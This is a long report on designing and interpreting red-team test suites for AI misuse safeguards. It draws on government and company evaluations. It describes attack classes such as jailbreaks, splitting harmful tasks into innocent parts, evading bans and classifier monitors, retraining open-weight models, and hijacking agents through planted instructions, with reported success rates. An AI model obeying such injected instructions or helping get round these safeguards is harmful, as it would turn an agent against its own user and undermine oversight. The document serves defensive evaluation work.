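These sources produce more candidate classes than a team can run, especially in the few days that AISI allows for its lightest tier of testing. A class belongs in the suite if it is within the attacker's means, relevant to a deployed safeguard, distinct from the classes already chosen, and repeatable across models.

An attack is within the attacker's means if the person in the profile could carry it out, even if someone else invented it. A novice can copy a published jailbreak, so more attacks come within a novice's means whenever somebody posts a new one. Testers have to recheck this criterion for each round of testing, even when the profile stays the same.

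A class of attack belongs in the suite only if it targets a safeguard that the product has. If a company lets anyone download a model, there is no account to ban, so a test of ban evasion is irrelevant to the downloaded copy. The suite's designers should also check that at least one class tests each safeguard, because a company may be relying on a protection that nobody has attacked.

Choosing classes of attack is harder before release because the safeguards may still change. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example that accompanies UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a fictional developer uses red-team results to argue that its safeguards are adequate. Its red team attacks "proxy safeguards", which are similar to the ones the developer will deploy. If the developer later replaces a filter, the testers may have spent their time on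 a weakness that the deployed system doesn't have, and have no results for the new filter.

Choosing distinct classes keeps a suite from measuring the same weakness many times. Two attacks with different wording belong in the same class if one repair would stop both. Testers rarely know in advance what a repair would do, but they can compare the attacks' results. If two attacks succeed and fail on the same requests across a range of models, the second adds little except the extra work of running it. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of coverage, because fifty variations on one disguise may look thorough in a report but leave every other kind of attack untested.

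A class of attack is repeatable if testers can run it on another company's model under the same rules. CAISI's full attack on ChatGPT Agent isn't repeatable, because it depended on flaws in one product. The finding is still valuable to OpenAI, but the attack can't serve as a standard test for Google's or Anthropic's models.

Repeatability can conflict with realism, since real attackers will use whatever works on the model they are attacking. The best compromise is to use the same classes of attack on every model but let the attacks within each class vary. For example, testers might try disguised requests on every model, with the same number of hours on each to find disguises that suit it. The scores then depend somewhat on the testers' skill and luck, but a suite of identical attacks is worse because it rewards developers who have already seen the attacks.

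### The classes side by side

| Attack class | What it tests | Attacker resources it assumes | Safeguard it probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Whether the model declines an undisguised harmful request | An ordinary account and no special skill | Refusal training and filters |
| Disguised requests | Whether the safeguards recognise a harmful purpose in an unusual form or a false context | An ordinary account, patience and perhaps published examples | Refusal training and input filters |
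| Universal jailbreaks | Whether one reusable input unlocks most requests in a domain | A published jailbreak, or specialist skill and time to find a new one | Refusal training and filters together, and the developer's speed in patching |
| Harmful tasks split into innocent-looking parts | Whether a user can obtain a dangerous result when no single request looks dangerous | Enough knowledge to combine the answers, or a weaker model that can | Monitoring across conversations |
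| Evasion of account controls | Whether a user can continue after a ban or get in without proper vetting | Money and identities for further accounts | Identity checks, usage limits and bans |
| Hijacking of agents through outside content | Whether a third party can redirect an agent that is working for someone else | A way to place content where the agent will read it | Training to resist such instructions, and limits on the agent's tools |
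| Retraining of open-weight models | Whether refusals survive when the attacker can alter the model | The model's weights, computing power and some engineering skill | Refusal training, since the developer's filters and bans no longer apply |

Plain requests are worth including, even if they look too easy, because results for the other classes are hard to interpret without them. If a model answers most harmful questions when asked directly, a high success rate for a jailbreak shows very little. In a result of roughly this kind, CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison.

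The last row of the table, retraining a downloaded model, can make most of the others irrelevant. Refusals do little to stop an attacker who has retrained the model, so what matters is what the model can do, which a capability evaluation measures. The other classes still apply to people who use the developer's own website or lack the skill to retrain a model. But if someone posts a retrained copy, even a novice may be able to use it, and testers should then treat this class of attack as available to novices.

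Account controls are the class most easily left out by accident, because exempting testers from bans is convenient for the first three rows of the table. For split tasks, the exemption can remove the safeguard under test, because a monitor that looks for suspicious patterns across a user's history has no effect if nobody acts on its warnings.

### What tests of single requests miss

Most misuse tests send one harmful request and grade the reply. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a benchmark for an attacker who avoids sending such a request. The attacker uses a strong model that has safeguards and a weak model that answers anything but lacks the knowledge to do the task alone. The attacker gets the strong model's help on pieces of the task that look innocent, then has the weak model combine the answers.

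The benchmark defines misuse uplift as the success rate of an attack on the strong model minus the success rate of the weak model working alone:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is a set of malicious tasks, and each r is the share of them completed accurately. The subtraction leaves out harm that was available anyway. If an attack on the strong model completes 80% of the tasks and a free model completes 78%, the uplift is two percentage points, although an ordinary report would give an attack success rate of 80%. This measure is narrower than the uplift in studies with human participants, because both rates come from models and nobody has to act on the answers.

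Existing question sets were unsuitable. Most models scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, once the researchers applied a simple jailbreak. That left little room for stronger models to score higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so it could not be used to test attacks on their safeguards.

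Brown and colleagues therefore wanted questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models without refusals can answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more dangerous and filtered the 4,800 results in stages:

1. They kept the 4,042 questions on which several strong, willing models agreed about the answer.
2. They kept the 1,227 of those that a safety-trained Claude model refused.
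3. They kept the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

In the last cut, weak models that anyone could download correctly answered the great majority of the questions that Claude had refused in at least two runs out of five. Refusing those questions therefore protected very little. A suite made of requests that sound dangerous could reward a company for withholding freely available information, which is a good reason to check each request against a weak model before including it.

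The researchers then tried several attacks on each strong model, calling it at most twelve times per task. For each model, the table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly when asked directly, with the most successful of four jailbreak methods, and with the more successful of two ways of splitting the task.

| Strong model | Plain request | Best jailbreak | Best split task |
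|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 looks safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 28 percentage points when the suite contains only jailbreaks, but the two look about equal when it also includes split tasks. The models and questions were the same, so the choice of attack classes changed the ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, splitting gained the attacker nothing over a jailbreak, presumably because their safeguards blocked fewer jailbreaks. Split tasks add the most information about the best-protected models, which are also the ones a government is most likely to test before release.

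The figures also show why the classes of attack should be distinct. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three single-turn jailbreak methods scored 88.7%, 88.0% and 88.7%. Testers could have dropped two of them from a suite and lost almost nothing, at least on that model.

If the weak model gets 25% right, as blind guessing would on questions with four options, splitting the task gives an uplift of about 26 points for GPT-5. The best jailbreak gives about minus 6, because GPT-5 still refused so often that the attacker would have done better by guessing.

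These numbers need some caution. The benchmark has only 50 biology questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, and small gaps between models aren't meaningful. No expert verified the answers, which were instead judged correct based on agreement between models. Claude's low scores on plain requests are partly a result of the selection process, which kept only questions that Claude had refused. Picking the right option is also much easier than carrying out laboratory work, and the models are all from 2025 or earlier. The exact percentages may not hold up, but the finding that single-request tests miss some misuse doesn't depend on them.

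Splitting a task also makes the attack harder to detect. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on individual prompts. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance level). Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on pieces of split tasks. After extra training on examples of the attacks it would face, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

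A monitor did better when it judged up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts together instead of judging each prompt alone. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small classifier and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. The monitor still produced many more false alarms when most of an attacker's prompts were harmless. It also works only if the company can link all of a person's prompts to one account, so testers who want a realistic result should combine split tasks with evasion of account controls at least once.

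Anthropic has since raised a related concern about its industry's methods. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, it argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal counts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A long conversation is easier for a safeguard to handle than a split task, because a filter can read the whole exchange.

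### When the attacker is a third party

In agent hijacking, the victim is the user of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. An attacker plants instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read during a task, and the agent carries them out. The attack is possible because current agents receive trusted instructions and untrusted outside material as one combined input.

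Hijacking tests are security tests that belong beside misuse tests. A requirement that "the safeguards must prevent users from doing X" doesn't cover hijacking, because the user never wanted X, and banning the user would punish the wrong person. The same bodies test for both because the skills overlap and a hijacked agent can do the same damage as a malicious user. They shouldn't combine the scores, because a model could refuse every question about pathogens and still send its owner's files to a stranger.

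CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much the result can depend on which attacks testers select within a class. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

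CAISI first spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding tasks to cover more risks. The new tasks involved running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing the user's data in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. The agent frequently complied with all three.

Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random subset of the workspace tasks for development and measured success on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the examples it was developed on. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. If CAISI had relied on the existing attacks, it would have reported that the agent was fairly robust. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need detailed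 knowledge of the target.

CAISI also looked separately at five of the attacker's tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. Success rates and consequences differed widely by task, but the average gives equal weight to stolen files and a harmless email, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well.

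These rates are out of date because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek's models and found them easier to hijack than leading American ones. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on securing agents against hijacking, backdoors and other attacks (CAISI, 2026). It also joined AISI, several AI companies and the security firm Gray Swan in analysing a public competition that produced far more attacks than CAISI's staff could have written.

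*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 participants against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with specialised tools, 15 coding agents and eight agents that operate a screen. In 32 scenarios, the attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, since that is often all the user reads. In the other nine, success depended on only the action or only the reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

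Those rates are lower than CAISI's 81%, but the two studies counted different things. CAISI's figure is the success rate of its best attack, while the competition's figures include every participant's failed attempts, and many participants were beginners. But participants could also see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would have to find that out, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

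CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. Designers who need attacks that are repeatable across models should therefore develop them on the most robust model available. If they start from a less robust model, their suite will make the more robust ones look more secure than they are.

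The organisers' public release is an extreme case because, for safety, they published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and on none of the closed models in the competition. A team that ran the set on one of those closed models would expect a success rate near zero and learn almost nothing about that model's security. AISI and CAISI received the full data, and CAISI says it will use the data to improve its own measurements. Gray Swan has continued to hold the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so participants are still producing new attacks.

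When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026, publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against the model. CAISI concluded that it was "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. The caution is justified, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also looked fairly safe against public attacks until somebody wrote new ones for it. It is hard to know from outside whether the centre has found anything similar in a newer model, since GLM-5.2 was still the latest assessment on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page in late November.

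## How closely the tests resemble real attackers

Representativeness is how closely the attacks and conditions in a test match those of the real attackers it is meant to simulate. A suite can include every relevant class of attack and still be a poor guide to real misuse if its testers spend most of their effort on attacks that hardly anyone uses, or work under conditions that no criminal would have.

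Which attackers a test should imitate depends on what a government wants to know. To estimate how often people who try to misuse a model succeed, the test has to copy what most of them do. A government may instead want an upper bound on what the most capable attacker could achieve, even if only a few such people exist. One test can't easily do both, because a realistic sample of attackers contains too few highly skilled ones to measure what they can do, and testing with elite specialists reveals very little about the average scammer.

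### Typical attackers and the most capable ones

To estimate what typical attackers achieve, testers need to know how often attackers use each class of attack as well as how often it works:

expected success = Σ (share of attempts × success rate), summed over all classes

Suppose there are only three classes of attack. Plain attacks ask for the harmful thing directly, recycled attacks reuse a published jailbreak, and custom attacks are new jailbreaks that a skilled attacker develops for the target model. The numbers below are invented.

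| Class | Share of attempts | Success rate against model A | Success rate against model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Recycled | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Custom | 2% | 90% | 30% |

For model A, the expected success rate is (0.80 × 0) + (0.18 × 0.02) + (0.02 × 0.90) = 0.0216, or about 2.2% of attempts. For model B, it is (0.80 × 0.01) + (0.18 × 0.10) + (0.02 × 0.30) = 0.032, or 3.2%, so model A looks safer.

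That comparison treats every success as equally harmful. People who can develop custom attacks are probably also better at using what they get from the model, so suppose each custom success does 50 times as much harm as any other. The harm per attempt is then 0.0036 + (50 × 0.018) = 0.90 units for model A and 0.026 + (50 × 0.006) = 0.33 units for model B, so model B is now much safer.

Model B comes out ahead once a successful custom attack does more than about 1.9 times the harm of other successful attacks, so a factor far smaller than 50 is enough to change the ranking. Even if all successes are equally harmful, B comes out ahead once custom attacks make up more than about 3.7% of attempts, rather than the assumed 2%, with the other two classes shrinking in proportion. Nobody knows the mix of real attacks that precisely. The success rates for each class are much more certain than any average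 of them, so testers should publish them separately and let readers apply their own weights.

The formula also treats the shares as fixed, which they aren't. If a developer blocks every published jailbreak, some of the people who relied on them will give up and others will learn to write their own.

A government that wants an upper limit on how well the most capable attacker could do can ignore the shares and use the most successful class of attack within that attacker's means, which gives 90% for model A and 30% for model B. The big advantage of this approach is that it needs no data on attackers' habits. However, someone more skilled than the red team may find a better attack. Developers can partly make up for this by giving testers help that attackers don't have, as two developers described doing in 2025.

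### What government testers had in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with AISI and CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes AISI's search for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both bodies' tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

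| What testers received | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Helpful-only versions | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected |
| Safeguards | Non-public prototypes | Prototypes before deployment, and later versions |
| Documents | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse | Details of the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests the company prohibits |
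| Feedback on an attack | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | The classifiers' scores |
| Enforcement | Account bans and some other protections switched off | No exemption mentioned |

The feedback testers get may matter most. An ordinary attacker learns only whether an answer came through, so a hundred failed attempts can look identical. A tester who sees the classifier's score knows which attempt came closest and can build on it. The monitor's reasoning is more informative still, because it can reveal why an attempt failed.

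With this help, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, and the two teams met about once a week. Some of the reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others exposed product configuration mistakes that let harmful content in or out without any safeguard checking it. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the government teams found, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

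CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which led to the combined attack described earlier, was closer to the conditions a real attacker would face. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the product's architecture, but it attacked the released version. It also used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. These flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

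Such combined tests are unusual. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming lacks proper "adversary emulation", the imitation of a realistic attacker, which they regard as the defining feature of red-teaming. None of the 99 papers they reviewed on AI red teams reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the 69 on cybersecurity red teams reported attacking an AI component. Real attackers will use whichever is weaker, the model or the software around it. A model can therefore do well on a jailbreak suite while a badly configured product around it lets through the content the suite tests for.

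### For and against privileged access

The companies and the testers agree that the access helped. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details". Anthropic says its documents let testers concentrate on promising areas, and that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model before adapting it to progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also made grading more precise.

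Speed matters because government teams have little time. In the earlier example, a funded group of fifteen had 26 times as many hours as a red team of five with three weeks. If privileged access saves the red team months of trial and error, it can make the test more realistic, even though no attacker would have the same access.

Testers also have reason to consider future attackers. A model may stay in use long after its launch tests, and in that time people publish jailbreaks, documents leak, employees leave and automated tools for finding attacks improve. An attack that needed inside information in the first week may not need it a year later. This reason is even stronger for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

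The objection to privileged access is that it makes a model look easier to misuse than it is now. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning, the details of the safeguards' design or an exemption from bans, so AISI could find failures that malicious users would be much less likely to encounter. By the end of the collaboration, AISI could develop a universal attack on the full system only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many moderation flags (warnings that a user may be breaking the rules). OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user doing the same work and that a ban would eventually have followed.

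OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it doesn't say how many flags there were or how many lead to a ban. Within those limits, the argument is still sound. If a newspaper reports that experts broke a chatbot's safeguards in six hours, readers will reasonably assume that a criminal could do the same, but the criminal's account might have been banned in the first twenty minutes.

Unequal access also distorts comparisons between companies. If one company shows testers its classifier scores and another doesn't, the first will probably look weaker, even if its safeguards are better. Ranking companies on these results would put the more open ones at a disadvantage, and in a voluntary system, companies could respond by giving testers less access.

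Testers can avoid much of the problem by developing an attack with every advantage, then having colleagues run the finished version from an ordinary account with all safeguards on. That shows whether the attack works against the real product, but it leaves out the flags an attacker would have triggered while developing it. Testers who are exempt from bans can count these flags during development. If development triggers 200 flags and the company bans an account after ten, a real attacker would have needed about 20 accounts, which might stop a novice but not an organised group.

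Bans matter less when attackers can easily replace their accounts, and recent cases suggest that some can do so without buying new ones. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes financially motivated hackers who stole AI access keys during their intrusions. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning that account would have cut off the victim as well as the thief. Google has also seen a market develop for underground services that resell unauthorised access to powerful models, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

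Access is still an obstacle for attackers. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's researchers called its cost "one of the primary barriers". Exempting a test from bans therefore makes it a very poor approximation of a novice with one subscription, but it may be a fair approximation of a criminal with a supply of stolen keys.

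### What companies see attackers doing

To estimate typical misuse, testers have to find out what attackers do. The best public source is the threat reports that AI companies publish about accounts they have banned.

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The accounts most commonly used Claude for preparation, with 69% using it to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

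The rarest uses tended to be the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The average was 46.8 for all accounts and 56.4 for those that used Claude for lateral movement. A suite that copied the frequencies in these data would test malware writing repeatedly but rarely test lateral movement, the activity most closely associated with high-risk attackers. This is the same problem as in the example of models A and B, except that it concerns the harmful requests in the suite rather than the ways past the safeguards.

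About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. A suite that only sends questions to a chatbot would therefore leave out the tool that most of these attackers used.

A test made up of separate requests can also miss how an attacker connects them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers set up Claude Code to conduct much of the operation itself. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers they rated as medium risk. The group differed from those attackers in having software that connected one stage of the attack to the next. Testers who grade each request separately can't tell this group from a far less dangerous one.

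The September report suggests that the attacker's own skill also matters less than it used to. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker with stolen keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom ran campaigns against many victims. The company says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Attackers can also download ready-made software that runs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. Testers who play a novice should therefore use such tools if a novice could find them, even if the resulting attacks look like the work of a professional team.

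OpenAI's reports cover a different selection of harms from the government suites. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) lists eight case studies in its contents, of which three concern scams and four concern covert influence operations. The government suites concentrate on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, the harms that officials most want to prevent, so they can't be representative of this traffic and weren't designed to be.

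Many requests in influence operations would be hard to test because they look harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. Real news outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles under invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The users needed no jailbreak to get an article edited, and a suite that graded only the request would grade the answer as harmless.

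Attackers also combine several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation, usually together with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Help Net Security reports that Google found a Chinese-linked espionage group that could send its requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. Tests of one model at a time can't reproduce this, although the split-task attacks that Brown and colleagues studied come fairly close.

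Google's reports also show how quickly attackers' methods can change. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it had not seen direct attacks on frontier models or AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, the well-resourced and usually state-backed hackers who stay in a network for a long time. In September it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November both statements were out of date, and a suite modelled on the attackers of February would have left out two kinds of attack that Google had since reported. According to Hindustan Times, a Google report describes software that found and exploited flaws with no human involved and was linked to attacks on French websites. The same report covers a North Korean group that tampered with Claude Code's settings so that it would install a backdoor on the user's machine.

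### What the threat reports miss

Threat reports cover only attackers who were detected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's sources as its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information, so an attacker who evades all of these won't be reported.

The attackers missing from a company's records probably differ from those who appear in them. Suppose a company detects half of all plain and recycled attempts but only one in twenty custom ones. With the shares from the earlier example, custom attacks would make up 2% of all attempts but only about 0.2% of the company's records. Testers who copied the mix of attacks in those records would give custom attacks about a tenth of their proper weight.

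Selecting cases for publication creates the opposite bias, towards skilled attackers. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues likewise selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which presumably favours people who used Claude heavily. There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel out the one that hides skilled attackers.

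Changes in detection can also affect trends. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that some of this rise may have come from Anthropic getting better at noticing dangerous users. But they also saw more attackers asking for help inside networks they had already entered.

Companies also see only what users do on their own services, so they have no record of someone who runs an open-weight model at home. When an attacker splits a project between providers, each has only part of the evidence. The attackers' own records are unreliable as well. OpenAI studied internal reports from a Russian influence operation in October 2026 and could not corroborate all the claims in them. According to CNA, the operators had asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit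 for, even if they had played no part in them.

The threat reports also don't explain well how attackers got past safeguards. The MITRE catalogue classifies what attackers wanted to do to a victim. It can help a designer choose realistic harmful requests, but it can't provide the shares of plain, recycled and custom attacks used in the formula. Companies could estimate those shares from their own logs, at least for detected misuse, and give them to government testers in confidence.

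Notices from government cyber agencies don't necessarily add independent evidence. ThaiCERT's *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks* (2026), for example, relays Google's findings that state-backed groups used Gemini to scout targets, write phishing messages and improve code, so treating it as a separate source would count Google's observations twice.

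Testers have almost no recorded attacks on the newest models to imitate. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. It credits these models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. That may well be right, but the lack of reported misuse could also be because Anthropic has restricted access to Mythos, or because anyone skilled enough to defeat the safeguards also avoided detection.

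Even with perfect detection, a sample of misuse cases can miss rare attackers. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen cases involves a certain kind of attacker, that kind could still account for about 0.3% of all cases (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of cases). If custom attacks were that rare in the earlier example, they would still do 0.003 × 0.90 × 50 = 0.135 units of harm per attempt against model A, nearly forty times as much as the plain and recycled attacks together. Threat reports can help testers imitate common attackers, but if the reports show no sign of a biological weapons project, that is a weak reason to leave such a project out of a suite.

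### Whom a paid crowd represents

Testers can also recruit many people and watch what they try, instead of reconstructing attackers from records. In the agent hijacking competition described earlier, for example, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. CAISI considers such competitions better than fixed lists of attacks for measuring how defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target.

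On that point, the competition was more realistic than a fixed suite, but its conditions favoured attackers in other ways. The organisers showed participants the conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, and gave them immediate feedback. They also asked companies that normally place filters in front of their models to switch those filters off. The results therefore measure the models' own resistance, and a product with its filters running might resist attacks better.

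Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. They identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In each of four of these groups, a single person had submitted every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. To a large extent, the competition served to find a few talented people whom nobody could have identified beforehand.

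The average success rate mixes these people with the beginners and weights each participant by how many attempts they chose to make. There is no reason to think real attackers come in the same proportions. The average is therefore hard to interpret as an estimate of typical misuse, and it is far too low to serve as an upper limit on a skilled attacker's success rate.

Which figure one uses makes a great difference to the comparison between models:

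| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

Gemini was seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude by the first measure and not quite three times as vulnerable by the second. The organisers left four trial scenarios out of these results. The second measure is closer to what a government needs if it wants to know what the most capable attackers can do, because a single success shows that a scenario can be broken. But it also depends on how many people took part, since more people making more attempts could have broken more scenarios. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

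Attacks also succeeded more often on agents with specialised tools (4.8% of attempts) than on coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. They caution that participants divided their effort unevenly, so the gap may have other causes. If their explanation is right, tests in simulated offices and web shops make agents look easier to hijack than they would be in real use.

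Prize money also affects who takes part and how long they persist. The three-week competition offered $40,000 in prizes, or about $86 per participant, which is enough to attract students, hobbyists and security professionals with free evenings, but not to keep a team of fifteen on one target for half a year. Participants could also switch freely between models and scenarios, whereas an attacker who wants a particular company's files can't move on to an easier victim without giving up that goal.

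This crowd probably best represents freelance attackers who are good at manipulating language models, have a few weeks and want quick results. Such attackers are a believable population for agent hijacking, where the main skill is writing text that an agent will obey. The crowd would be a poor stand-in for people trying to make a biological weapon, since most contestants would not know which questions to ask or whether an answer was any good. Anthropic similarly says that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, bring it many varied reports about its defences, while specialists find the subtle problems that require deep technical knowledge.

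CAISI and AISI hold the competition's full data, so they could separate typical attackers from the most capable ones, whom the published average combines. They could rank participants by their success in the first half of the competition, then compare the top ten with everyone else in the second half. This would show how much of the difference was skill rather than luck, and would measure the gap between the two groups for at least one class of attack.

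## Assembling and grading a fixed suite

To build and use a suite of fixed attacks, testers write harmful requests, check them, combine them with attacks, sample the combinations, run the sample and grade the answers. A mistake at any step changes the final score, often in a way that readers can't detect.

Governments mostly keep their suites private. The best-documented recent example comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

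### Writing and checking the requests

Many requests sound dangerous only because the user states a criminal purpose, and without it they are ordinary questions that a search engine could answer. If a suite includes such requests, an attack can "succeed" by hiding the purpose, and the testers will record a jailbreak even though nobody obtained anything dangerous.

FAR.AI wrote half of its 360 requests to avoid this problem. These 180 requests, called DeepHarm, ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use and never state a purpose. The other 180, called Propensity, are less technical and openly harmful. Each domain has 36 requests of each type.

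For DeepHarm, FAR.AI divided each domain into six subdomains. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote 450 candidate requests, 15 for each subdomain. It then removed stated intentions and any wording that suggested a legitimate use. Three other open-weight models rated the candidates, because commercial models often refused to. FAR.AI's staff reviewed the models' disagreements and chose six requests per subdomain.

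Two outside specialists then rated each request on whether it made scientific sense, whether it was clearly harmful, and whether a user could make it sound innocent without changing its content. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where industry and teaching use many of the same procedures. A model that answers one of those requests may be answering a question a working chemist would ask.

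FAR.AI also avoided the most extreme scenarios, because safeguards may recognise them more easily and because they would not cover many of the areas where a malicious user might look for help.

To check whether the requests were too easy, FAR.AI sent each one ten times with no attack. It counted a model as complying with a request if any of the ten answers passed grading. Grok complied with 15 of the 360 requests, GPT and Gemini with one each, and Claude with none. Nearly all the successes in the main test must therefore have come from the attacks.

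FAR.AI also asked each model to classify the requests, and the models labelled all but one as harmful. That check shows little about Claude, because Anthropic's filters had blocked every plain request before the model could answer, and FAR.AI counted a blocked classification as a "harmful" label.

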